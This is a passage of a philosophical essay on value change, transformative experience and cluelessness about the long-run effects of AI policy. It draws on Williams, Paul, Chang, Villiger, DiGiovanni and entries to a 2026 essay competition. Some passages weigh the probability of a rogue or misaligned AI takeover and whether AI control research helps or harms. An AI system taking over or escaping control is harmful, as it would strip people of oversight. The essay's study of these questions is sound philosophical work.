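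Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on a fixed list of goods. Sustainability became a widely recognised value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy, once mainly about physical space, now largely concerns information. These examples also show a limit of Hopster's own test. Someone in 1800 would have had little basis for predicting that sustainability would become a value, so a test that excludes knee-scratching may also exclude values that people will later take for granted. Hopster can reply that possibilities become more or less realistic as circumstances change, but this doesn't help anyone who needs to look a century ahead.

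For practical purposes, Hopster recommends focusing on realistic changes in values that would do serious harm, without estimating how likely each one is. He compares this to planning for the collapse of a major Atlantic current, which climate scientists have called highly unlikely but which would be disastrous. The advice is sensible for an engineer who wants an adaptable design. But while almost anyone would consider a flooded city bad, people who have given up privacy may not share our view that losing it is harmful.

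Lundgren (2023) proposes in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism* that the research should focus on disagreements and on comparing different axiologies. This is a useful amendment because people disagree about values now as well as across time. People who value self-government for its own sake and people who value it for its results disagree about the contented country, but both would reject a country where machines ruled badly and nobody could remove them. Comparing axiologies could reveal more verdicts like this that don't require choosing between them.

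### When a way of life is too distant to judge

Williams questions whether every way of life is open to judgement. He distinguishes real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real for a group of people if each outlook is a real option for them, meaning they already hold it or could adopt it. To adopt it, they must be able to live by it in their actual circumstances while keeping their hold on reality and without extensive self-deception. The life of a medieval samurai is not a real option for anyone today, because no one can restore the society that gave that life its meaning.

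Under what Williams calls the relativism of distance, people can apply words like "good" and "wrong" to another outlook only in a real confrontation with it. In a notional confrontation, appraisal is out of place, so they make no judgement. This is closer to silence than to suspended judgement, because on this view the question itself is misplaced.

The view is narrower than most relativism. It applies only to whole ways of life, so we can still call a particular samurai cruel. It doesn't require tolerance of other living cultures, since Williams thinks all confrontations between cultures are real in the modern world. He also allows that justice may be an exception, because past societies had their own ideas of justice and ours descend from them.

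*A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams, says that he hardly changed the argument after first giving it in 1974, and that it is too compressed. It does need more support at one point, because people judge things for reasons other than deciding whether to adopt them. A historian may condemn a society built on human sacrifice, such as that of the Aztecs, to warn readers about something in their own, even though none of them could adopt the Aztec way of life.

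Williams treats future societies as a unique case because our confrontation with their values can be purely notional, yet we have some responsibility for those values. We can try to fix them in advance or refuse to, and he thinks we should refuse: "We should not try to seal determinate values into future society." We could try this confidently only if we believed that our values were objective, and he considers that belief a mistake. He thinks we should instead leave later people the resources for an adequate life, what we take to be our knowledge, and the practice of free inquiry. He allows that we may try to pass on more to our own children.

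### A future that people are helping to build

Whether the contented country is a real option depends partly on when it arrives. For people today, the outlook of the year 3000 is probably as remote as the samurai's. But if AI could create the contented country by 2050, many of today's voters would live in it. Residents deciding whether to replace their town's elected council with an AI system face a real confrontation, because they could actually lead either way of life. Williams's relativism therefore doesn't excuse them from taking a view.

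Fast change and long lives both make people more likely to live to see a transformed society. Someone who expected to live Bostrom's 1,400 years might one day belong to the society they were judging. But they might be able to live there happily only after someone had altered their values. If this was done by deceiving them, the new outlook would fail Williams's condition for a real option. His condition doesn't clearly settle the matter if the change was made openly and with their agreement. Williams says that other groups stand at varying distances from us, so judgement need not lose its point at an exact date.

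Williams's advice isn't neutral, even about the remote future. If the contented people could still question their arrangements and bring back elections, he would presumably leave the judgement to them. If the systems had removed their ability to question those arrangements, our generation would have failed to pass on free inquiry, which is what he most wanted it to pass on. He admits the tension, since handing down free inquiry also favours some forms of life over others.

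There is also a case for fixing values in advance when we expect them to get worse. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs them over to the peasants in advance and makes his wife promise not to cancel the gift, even if he asks her to when he is older. Parfit thinks she should keep the promise. But the young man restrains his own later greed, whereas a generation that fixes its successors' values restrains other people, who may have learnt something since.

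In 1985 hardly anyone had the power to restrain remote generations in this way. *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Williams had already written that if new developments gave us more influence over remote generations' outlooks, we would do better not to use it. AI developers can follow this advice only in part. They can't build a capable AI without preferences, and even an AI that protects free inquiry or lets people correct it has values that someone chose. If developers refuse to choose, a less scrupulous rival could choose instead. They can still choose values that let later people change them.

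## Choosing a life that nobody can yet imagine

A standard of value is useful only to someone who can tell how well a life meets it. If the value of a life depends partly on what it is like to live, then estimating q, Bostrom's symbol for the value of a year after superintelligence, requires some idea of what such a year would be like. L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes can't know what a life would be like until they live it, and that the usual method of rational choice then fails.

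### The vampire's offer

In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul (2014) imagines a woman with one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would permanently give her new senses, immortal strength and great elegance. Her friends, whose lives and interests were much like hers, have all accepted and say they would never go back. They reassure her that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens. When she asks what being a vampire is like, they say she would have to become one to know.

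Paul concludes that the woman can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like. The reasoning has five steps.

1. To choose rationally, a person compares the options' expected values, which requires a value for each possible outcome.
2. Part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, which depends on what it is like to live through it.
3. To find that subjective value, the person has to imagine living through the outcome.
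4. Nobody can imagine an experience of a kind they have never had.
5. So the woman has no value to enter for becoming a vampire, and she can't finish the calculation.

Paul's argument counts against refusing because of what life as a vampire will be like just as much as against accepting for that reason, so it doesn't favour caution. The woman can't assign a value to that life, but this doesn't mean its value is low. If she refuses because drinking blood sounds disgusting, she is guessing how a vampire would feel about blood, and her guess is no better than an enthusiast's.

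In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul gives the more ordinary example of durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer". A tourist who has never tasted it can't say whether she prefers it to pineapple, but she can toss a coin because only her breakfast is at stake. The vampire's bite is more serious because it would also permanently change what the woman cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it and changes what matters to her. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for a deaf adult, getting an implant that would let him hear.

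In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) finds that most critics reject one of Paul's three assumptions: that people should deliberate by consulting their own values and credences, that subjective value is central to these decisions, and that imagination is the way to discover it. Many economists would reject the first, because they call a choice rational if it is consistent with the person's other choices, whatever she was thinking. The vampire's offer raises no special difficulty under that definition, but the definition is little help to someone still deciding whether to accept.

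### Putting probabilities on the unknown value

*Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson 2017) argues that new experiences pose no general problem for rational choice. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (Bykvist 2019) explains that a person needs only reasonable credences about whether she will like a new life, and how much, even if she doesn't know what it feels like.

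Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, applies this idea to Mike May, who regained partial sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, May might have given seeing a 50 per cent chance of being thrilling, a 35 per cent chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10 per cent chance of being frightening. He had been thrilled, depressed and frightened before, so he could put a rough value on each. Suppose, for illustration, that the values are +60, −40 and −20, that the remaining 5 per cent is neutral, and that staying blind is worth 0. The expected value of the operation is then:

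0.50 × 60 + 0.35 × (−40) + 0.10 × (−20) = 30 − 14 − 2 = +14

May should have the operation, even though he can't imagine seeing.

This method works as long as the new experience will be about as good or bad as experiences the person already knows. Suppose the woman is 90 per cent sure that a vampire's life falls within the human range, with an average value of −10, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is better than any human life. If "better" means +50, the expected value is −9 + 5 = −4 and she should refuse. If it means +500, the expected value is −9 + 50 = +41 and she should accept. She cannot tell from her experience which number is nearer the truth. Chang accepts that becoming a vampire is a plausible exception, because it would involve basic abilities that no human has ever used.

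Bykvist and Stefánsson find one other exception, a person they call a texture fetishist. She cares about the exact quality of an experience, apart from whether it is pleasant or she likes it. Even if she knew how happy and how rich she would be as a parent, and how happy her child would be, she still couldn't decide whether to have a child. Bykvist thinks such people are rare, and that nobody is rationally required to become one.

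### Asking people who have changed

The obvious source for May's probabilities is people who have already gained their sight. Paul agrees that such testimony is evidence but considers it incomplete. In the vampire case, the woman's friends now have a vampire's preferences, so their delight may not show that the life is good by her present preferences.

Testimony can still correct what people wrongly imagine. According to Villiger's survey, people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their own well-being higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with those conditions. Part of the gap may arise because illness changes what patients want. But if healthy people expect constant misery, they are mistaken, and patients can correct them.

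Paul also worries that people who rely on statistics give up some of their autonomy. Her example is Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy, but decides against it because research suggests that she would be happier without one. Paul calls this choice bizarre. Bykvist replies that Sally wants to be happy and is using the evidence to achieve it, much as someone who can't taste a wine before buying it relies on a critic who knows her preferences. This seems right if Sally is deciding for the sake of happiness, but if she wanted a child for some other reason, the research wouldn't address that reason.

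The harder problem is knowing which people's reports apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all mothers call giving birth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Researchers can allow for such a difference once they have found it. But when an experience is new, nobody knows which differences matter, and the first people to try it have the least evidence.

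### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for the woman to ask whether she wants to discover what a vampire's life is like and who she would become, since she can't judge beforehand whether that life would be good for her. If she values the discovery regardless of how the life turns out, she can rationally accept.

Few philosophers have adopted this solution, and the survey gives three reasons. First, Paul says the unknown quality of the new life could outweigh everything the woman knows, so it could outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, if the discovery is valuable because of how it feels, she can't know that value in advance either. Third, a wish for discovery doesn't help someone choose between two lives that are both new to her.

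Bykvist adds that curiosity is a good reason to taste durian but a frivolous one for most big decisions. Someone who says "I joined the war because I wanted to know how it felt to fight" has ignored whether the war was just and who might die in it. A head of state who transformed everyone's life out of curiosity would be worse than the soldier, because they would also be choosing for other people.

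Other philosophers accept that people can't foresee what transformative experiences will be like, and ask how to live with that. Marcus Arvan recommends becoming resilient, since nobody can plan life beyond a certain point. This is sensible advice for people whose lives AI will change whatever they choose, though it doesn't help anyone decide whether to bring the change about.

### Goods that don't depend on how they feel

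Chang denies that choices about new experiences pose a problem for any standard theory of rational choice, even if nobody can know what the experiences will be like. May had reasons to choose sight other than the sensation of seeing. Sight could bring him closer to his wife and children and make him less dependent on others for everyday tasks. He could value these benefits in advance, and Chang thinks they would let him put a rough value on the whole outcome.

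How much this helps depends on how large the unknown part is. Suppose the goods May can foresee are worth +30 compared with staying blind. If the feel of seeing could add or subtract at most 20, the total lies between +10 and +50, and he should have the operation. If it could add or subtract 60, the total lies between −30 and +90, and the foreseeable goods don't show whether he should have it. Chang's comparisons make the method look more decisive than it is. She points out that having a child is better than being skinned alive, but couples usually compare it with not having a child.

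Chang thinks the real challenge to standard theories comes from choices that transform people in the act of choosing. When a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to work in a war zone, her commitment gives her reasons she didn't have before. A society might also commit itself to a new way of life, but it is hard to see how the majority's commitment could create reasons for people who voted against it.

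### When a whole society changes

A deaf adult considering an implant can talk to people who have one, but nobody has lived in a society run by superintelligence. This makes Paul's problem worse, because Chang's replies to it rely heavily on records of how other people responded, and she concedes that such records won't help much with abilities new to humankind.

If the changes arrive gradually, the first people to try them could advise the rest. But their reports might not apply once everyone has followed. The first lawyer with an enlarged memory, for example, may love it because no other lawyer has one. A town that adopted the whole way of life would provide better evidence, especially if its people could leave.

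A drawback of gradual change is that citizens might agree to each small step towards a new society without ever considering the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes love in a similar way. Having coffee with someone isn't transformative, and neither is dinner, but after some decades the couple have become people they couldn't have imagined. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a great change, which means facing it as one's own choice, and drifting into it through inertia, and applies it to groups as well as individuals. Slow change gives people more chances to stop, but only if someone occasionally asks where it is leading.

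A decision about a whole society also binds people who didn't make it, which in one respect weakens Paul's problem. She objects that someone who chooses her own life from statistics leaves herself out of the decision. But a health minister deciding whether to fund implants should rely on statistics, and nobody expects her to imagine what hearing would be like for her. Large numbers also make the overall result easier to predict. If 80 per cent of recipients are glad of the implant, a patient doesn't know whether she will be one of them, but the minister can be fairly sure that about 80,000 of the next 100,000 will be glad. This advantage disappears when the life is new to everyone, because the minister may then be wrong about all of them.

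In another respect, binding others makes the problem worse, because meaningful consent is harder to obtain. Medical ethicists disagree about whether patients can give informed consent to therapy with psychedelic drugs, which may change their values in ways they can't foresee. According to Villiger's survey, defenders point out that patients already consent to psychotherapy, which can also change them. Critics answer that psychotherapy works slowly, and a patient who dislikes its effects can presumably stop. Even the worldwide majority that Häggström asks for would show only that people were willing to take the risk, not that they understood the life they were accepting.

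Many of the things people care about don't depend on new kinds of experience, and this weakens Paul's problem most. Paul herself accepts that a swimmer knows, without imagining it, that being eaten by a shark would be horrible. People can judge extinction, constant pain and arbitrary imprisonment in the same way. The judgment about freedom is less secure than those about survival and pain, because people like those in the contented country might not miss being free.

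These familiar goods support some hopes as well as fears. A parent knows what it would mean for a child to survive leukaemia, so Paul's argument barely weakens Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases. It is a much stronger objection to the hope that life after superintelligence will be ten times better than ours, because that hope depends on experiences nobody has had. The fear that a very long life would be empty also depends on such experiences, at least once people's minds have changed as much as their lifespans.

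### Whether an AI could tell us

An AI might be able to work out what people can't imagine. But Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that an AI couldn't make transformative choices rational, even if it drew only correct conclusions from its data.

One difficulty in predicting how much a woman would value parenthood is that the right data don't exist. A system can learn to predict reoffending from records of who reoffended, but here it would need other parents' values on a scale that she shares. If a stranger abroad says it is 40 degrees outside, you don't know whether to wear a coat until you know which scale he is using. Nobody has found the fixed points needed to convert one person's scale of value into another's. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people use the words differently. Film recommendation systems avoid this problem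 by learning from what viewers choose. That doesn't work for parenthood, because the people who chose it didn't know beforehand whether it was the better option for them.

Villiger doesn't think more personal data would help. Some bioethicists have proposed a system that would use a patient's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment she would want. For a decision about parenthood, it might count the baby videos she watches, but it would also need a general rule about how much people who watch them like being parents. Villiger sees a dilemma in that the predicted values either concern parenthood but come from other people like her, or are her own but concern something else.

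This dilemma seems less serious than the lack of data. Every prediction about a person relies on other cases, but it is still about that person, as when a surgeon estimates your chance of survival. An AI trained on a million diaries from before and after the birth of a first child might predict a good deal about how a reader would experience becoming a parent. Villiger replies that even an accurate prediction wouldn't settle how much weight she should give her present preferences against her later ones, and Pettigrew's work on changing selves shows how much can depend on those weights.

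Nobody has lived in a society transformed by AI, so there are no diaries describing what it is like. Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis by reasoning alone, but it couldn't produce records of those lives that way. An AI might instead develop a theory of the brain that predicted how much people would enjoy experiences they had never had. That would be enough for Bykvist, but not for a "texture fetishist", who also cares about the particular feel of an experience. Before anyone could trust the theory's predictions about radically altered brains, researchers would have to alter some brains and check the predictions against the results.

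People might also talk to a digital twin, an AI that imitates them as they would be after the change. Villiger doubts that someone considering parenthood would learn more from such a twin than from a real parent who used to be like her. For a new society, there is no such person to ask, and so no way to check whether the twin is accurate.

Ji worries that AI predictions can make a deeply uncertain future look like an ordinary risk. A student may choose computer science because AI has made it look like a safe career, and then find that AI now does much of the simple programming that beginners used to do. AI can also make its predictions come true by changing the people they are about. Villiger describes how a film service might keep recommending a kind of film to a viewer who only moderately enjoys it, until she comes to like it more. If an AI predicted that people would love a new society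 and then helped to shape their tastes, their later enthusiasm wouldn't show that it had understood them when it made the prediction.

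## Weighing consequences that are mostly unforeseen

Even if an AI could tell us what every possible life would be like, someone deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI would still have to work out which lives each choice would lead to. Most of the consequences lie far in the future, and many are ones no one has thought of. Some philosophers conclude that we are clueless about such choices, meaning that we have no justified view on which option is better overall.

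### Hurricanes and population growth

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in a 2000 paper. Richard Chappell explains in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) that Lenman distinguished an action's visible consequences from its invisible ones, which nobody could know about. A doctor who saves a child can see the child recover, but not what the child's descendants will do over the next thousand years. One of them might start a war or prevent one. These invisible consequences could easily matter more than the child's recovery.

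The obvious reply is that the unforeseen consequences cancel out. If the doctor has no more reason to expect a war from saving the child than from letting it die, she can ignore the war and save the child. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts something like this for some cases, which she calls "simple cluelessness", in a 2016 paper quoted in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*. For example, moving your hand to the left might disturb the air and eventually cause a hurricane in Bangladesh, but so might keeping it still.

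She thinks the reply fails in cases of complex cluelessness, where we have real arguments on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. For example, some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the fact that neither side has won doesn't justify a credence of exactly one half in each. Similarly, the reasons for developing AI faster and for developing it more slowly concern different things, and nothing guarantees that they balance.

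Effective altruists try to find the ways of doing the most good. Mogensen argued in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that if the indirect effects of our actions matter most and we can't tell what they will be, then many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed conflict with a plausible rule for decisions under deep uncertainty.

### The argument from unawareness

Greaves's examples involve considerations that people can at least list. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes the problem worse, because some possible consequences have not occurred to us at all and we have conceived of others only roughly. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous number of possible worlds, which may differ greatly in value.

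In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) asks when we can justifiably prefer one action to another on impartial grounds. By this he means comparing the actions' possible consequences for everyone they might affect, however distant. His argument has three premises.

1. **Normative premise.** To justify an impartial preference for A over B, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks good as a rule of thumb.
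2. **Conceptual premise.** If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised value of A to be higher than that of B, or lower, or equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
3. **Empirical premise.** Our understanding of any pair of actions is in fact that coarse, if only because of unawareness.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. This would apply to giving money to a hospital as much as to regulating AI. Honesty, compassion and love for particular people can still guide our choices, because none of them depends on adding up consequences over the whole future.

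The empirical premise needs the most support. People who eat a sandwich are also unaware of some possible consequences, but they understand food fairly well and have eaten many sandwiches without harm. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither that understanding nor that track record for our effects on the whole future. A well-meaning person in the Middle Ages might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. More recently, people who warned that advanced AI would be dangerous may have helped inspire the companies now building it. People have repeatedly discovered considerations like these that made an apparently good plan look bad, so we will probably discover more.

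We also can't assume that the consequences we have missed are evenly balanced. Suppose a woman lists ten effects of slowing down AI, and seven are good. If most of her friends favour slowing down, the effects that nobody has mentioned to her may be mostly bad. If she tends to notice bad effects before good ones, the effects she has missed may be mostly good. She knows that her list is a biased sample but not in which direction, which is different from knowing that it is unbiased. Her list might still be weak evidence for slowing down. DiGiovanni would answer that weak evidence can't settle a choice between incomparable options, just as a small raise doesn't settle the choice between working as a village doctor and playing in an orchestra.

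### What DiGiovanni doesn't claim

The argument is easy to mistake for a cruder one. In August 2026 the EA Forum published essays attacking it during *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, and soon afterwards DiGiovanni listed the misunderstandings he had found in them. These are the main ones.

| He doesn't claim that | He does claim that |
|---|---|
| we must know which action our idealised self would favour | we must have some expectation about it, however rough |
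| we have no reasons for preferring one action | our reasons, taken together, favour neither |
| a judgement is arbitrary unless it has a formal justification | a judgement is arbitrary if we have no better justification for it than for a rival judgement |
| intuitive judgements are never justified | the bare intuition that A is impartially better than B is not justified |
| the mere possibility of unknown reasons against an action is enough to stop us preferring it | there are positive arguments that weighty reasons exist on both sides, and that their balance is unclear |
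| predicting effects on the whole future differs in kind from predicting everyday effects | the difference is one of degree, but a very large one |
| we are clueless because some consequences are entirely unforeseeable | we are clueless because we have ambiguous information about consequences that we can't picture in detail |

The last row shows why he isn't just repeating Lenman. Someone with no information about a consequence might reasonably leave it out, as with the hurricane, but that is harder to justify when there are hints that the consequence is large and the hints conflict.

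Because DiGiovanni admits that the difference is one of degree, he has to say how coarse is too coarse. He draws the line where the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where this line falls, and argues that a person's best guess about the impartial good is justified in at least some contrived situations.

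### Faster or slower AI

A policy that slowed the development of the most capable AI by ten years would give safety researchers more time, but people would die whom earlier AI could have saved. It might also let careless developers catch up with careful ones. Weighing these effects is a hard problem of a familiar kind, and Bostrom's timing model shows how someone might calculate an answer for people alive today.

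If slowing down makes human extinction less likely, an impartial judge also has to ask whether human survival makes the universe better. *An Evolutionary Argument* lists matters that bear on this, including whether people will stop farming animals that live miserable lives, whether they will spread wildlife to other planets, whether AI systems can suffer, and whether some other civilisation would eventually take humanity's place and behave better. Any of these could reverse her verdict, and they affect one another. For instance, a slower transition might leave humans in charge, which would be good for digital minds if humans were kind to them and terrible if they weren't.

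DiGiovanni works through a related case in numbers. Research on AI control tries to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have the wrong goals. Suppose it makes a future run by a rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely, a future shaped by benevolent people 1 point more likely and one shaped by malevolent people 0.1 points more likely, with the remaining 0.9 points going to other futures. On one set of guesses, these four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0. The research then changes the expected value of the future by

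−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, and the research does harm.

Many readers will doubt that a future shaped by benevolent people could be worth less than a third of one run by a rogue AI. But the sign of the total can also change for a more ordinary reason. In another pair of estimates, the research either lowers the chance of a rogue AI by half a percentage point or raises it by the same amount, perhaps because companies that have control measures grow complacent. The total is +0.0005 in the first case and −0.0045 in the second. DiGiovanni uses these figures to show that guesses he considers reasonable can lead to opposite conclusions about whether control research is good. He calls them wild guesses, and they can't show that the research is bad.

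### Requiring every distribution to agree

DiGiovanni gets from such disagreement to incomparability by using the maximality rule, which left the official with no preference between permitting a technology and banning it. Under this rule, we may prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value on every distribution in our representor, the set that represents our imprecise credences. If neither option meets this test, we may choose either.

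JohannWolfgang (2026), in *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, gives the example of someone whose credence that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose, for illustration, that lowering the risk is worth 100, raising it is worth −100, and nothing else matters. With a credence of p, the pause has an expected value of

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

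The expected value ranges from −10 to +30, so the rule yields no preference. If further thought raised her lowest probability from 0.45 to 0.51, the expected value would range from +2 to +30, and she should prefer the pause.

The rule has a natural defence. Someone with a set of probability distributions could get a verdict by averaging them, but she would have to decide how much weight each deserves. If she could do that without being arbitrary, she wouldn't have needed a set. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni concedes that the rule permits a very wide variety of actions, but he attributes this to the enormous ambition of trying to improve the future for everyone, not to the rule.

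Other rules for imprecise credences don't necessarily help. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* recommends comparing the worst case of each option, which gives an answer more often. But in the paper's example, the choice between pausing AI and continuing, the worst cases tie as well.

The competition drew 76 entries. Its judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and the researcher Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni draws on. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they did not award a further prize of up to $50,000. All three had helped to develop the case for cluelessness, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the case is sound, and their reasons are more useful.

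### Tossing a coin

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley, 2026), the winning essay, accepts the maximality rule but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can choose at random. This simplified example shows the expected values of three actions under two probability distributions.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
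| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Neither A nor B is better than C on both distributions, so under the rule we don't prefer either of them to C. But the coin toss is better than C on both, so we should prefer the toss to C. This means that one action is sometimes preferable to another.

In Thornley's own, starker example, one option saves 100 lives if some proposition is true, another saves 100 if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Someone with no idea whether the proposition is true can toss a coin between the first two options and expect to save 50 lives either way. Thornley also thinks that saving only one life would be wrong even if no coin were available, although neither of the first two options saves more lives in expectation under every probability we could assign to the proposition. If he is right, the normative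 premise is false, because we can be justified in rejecting an option without expecting our idealised selves to rank any particular alternative above it.

The coin toss is preferable only to options that do poorly on every distribution. If C scored 6, it would be better than the toss. With AI, A might be halting development completely, B developing the technology as fast as possible, and C a compromise such as building it slowly under close supervision. If the compromise does poorly on both distributions, we should prefer to toss a coin between A and B, which sounds absurd as public policy. Thornley's argument doesn't count against the compromise if it is a good hedge.

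He then recommends choosing an action that is the single best on at least one probability distribution. In practice, we could pick the action with the highest expected value under the probabilities we would give if forced to name precise numbers, which would return clueless people almost to where they started.

Clifton liked the argument but replied that being best on one distribution is very weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible on another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution but terrible on another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He didn't want such weak support to override other moral views. He also disliked preferring a coin toss to C when we know that, however the coin lands, we will no longer prefer the action it picks to C. Thornley answered that his rule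 never requires tossing a coin, since a mixture of actions is never the single best option.

Another difficulty is telling which actions are never best. Thornley had proposed comparing an action with slightly different ones. He argued that no amount of armchair reflection could show that giving $5 to a particular charity is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01, so giving exactly $5 can't be best. A commenter pointed out that the three gifts might be equally good, so $5 could still be joint best. Thornley agreed that his test didn't work and that the remaining test, asking directly whether reflection could ever show an action to be best or joint best, is much harder to apply. His logical objection to the conclusion still holds, but it offers little help with a decision as complicated as how fast to develop AI.

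### Preferring by degrees

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, criticizes the maximality rule because it lets a single probability distribution block a preference that all the others support. He imagines people who face torture for life. We can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges, across the distributions, from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. The rule gives us no preference for acting. But if slight new evidence changed the worst case from adding a nanosecond to preventing one, the rule would give us a full preference for acting.

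He thinks preferences should come in degrees, as beliefs do. One simple measure takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, finds the difference, and divides it by the sum of the two half-widths. Suppose option A ranges from −20 to 60 and option B from −30 to 40, and neither is better on every distribution. The midpoints are 20 and 5, and the half-widths are 40 and 35, so the degree of preference for A is

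(20 − 5) / (40 + 35) = 15/75 = 0.2

This is a weak preference, whereas the maximality rule gives none. With ranges of −1 to 100 and −100 to 1, the measure gives 0.98, close to a full preference.

The torture case is a strong objection to the maximality rule. It is less clear that the midpoint measure can guide us when the ends of the ranges are guesses. If A's lower end were −60 instead of −20, its midpoint would be 0 and the result would be −5/95, or about −0.05, a slight preference for B. Clifton was unmoved mainly because of this kind of vagueness. He thinks the boundaries of our representors are so fuzzy in practice that we couldn't even say whether A is preferable to some degree. Mogensen was unsure how to understand a graded answer to the question of whether to prefer A, which looks like a yes-or-no question.

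Clifton also objected that adding the same background event to both options can reverse the measure's verdict. Vinding supplied an example with four distributions.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Background event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

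Adding the event gives B the higher midpoint instead of A, even though the event is the same under both options. Vinding replied that this reversal may be principled, since the background changes the range of totals we should expect. I find that hard to accept. A government comparing two AI laws shouldn't reverse its choice because of an asteroid that neither law affects. But he doesn't insist on midpoints, and other graded measures may avoid the problem.

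### Leaving out what we are clueless about

Someone who is clueless about an action's distant effects might set them aside and decide based on the other effects, which philosophers call bracketing. She holds only that the distant effects give her no usable reason for or against the action, whereas assuming that they cancel out would be a claim about their total.

The difficulty is deciding what to set aside. The other essay that shared second place, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a bottom-up version. According to Aldred and Tremlett, this version asks which option is better for each person, leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the rest. A top-down version starts with the largest group whose combined interests give a clear answer. This invented example shows how much can depend on which version is used. The numbers are the effects of doing A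 instead of B.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −2 |
| Bob | −2 | +10 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +7 | +7 |

Top-down bracketing recommends A, since the total is +7 on both distributions. Bottom-up bracketing recommends B, because we leave out Ann and Bob when we can't tell whether A is better for Ann or for Bob, and A is certainly worse for Carol. *Impartial Partially* argues that the bottom-up recommendation is right, because our reasons for helping come from particular people, not from a total, and only Carol has a definite complaint.

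Mogensen wasn't convinced, because the answer can depend on how we identify people. If we speak of "whoever gains" and "whoever loses" instead of Ann and Bob, the gainer certainly gets +10 and the loser −2. Everyone's interests are then clear, and even bottom-up bracketing recommends A. DiGiovanni was more sympathetic to the approach and said the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version, but he doubted that it would guide action. Giving money to prevent malaria will be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we would still have to weigh their interests and would be clueless about the balance.

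Bottom-up bracketing would have a strange effect on decisions about AI. Suppose we can't tell whether an early launch of superintelligence would be better for most people, including everyone not yet born, but it would clearly be better for people who will otherwise die within months. We would then leave out everyone else and decide for the whole species based only on the interests of the terminally ill. It is hard to believe that those interests, though they should count, are the only ones that should.

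### Difficulty and cluelessness

Chappell rejects the whole line of argument. He admits that it is often extremely hard to know what would be best, and that he is frequently unsure himself. But he takes cluelessness to be the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically reach a reasonable judgement, however carefully they looked. Difficulty is poor evidence for that claim, because people can go on investigating a difficult question.

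He compares DiGiovanni to a radical sceptic who doubts that the external world exists. We may be unable to refute the sceptic, but we can be more confident that the external world exists than that all the sceptic's premises are true. Similarly, he is less confident in DiGiovanni's premises taken together than in the claim that starting a nuclear war would be impartially worse than not starting one.

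DiGiovanni replies to this kind of objection in *Cluelessness* that we can't directly perceive that one action has better total consequences than another. He argues that our confidence has to come from weighing the consequences, and if we can't weigh them, we shouldn't trust an intuition about the result. This is a fair answer, but it requires him to accept that we have no impartial reason, on balance, to avoid a nuclear war, though we would still have every other kind of reason to avoid it.

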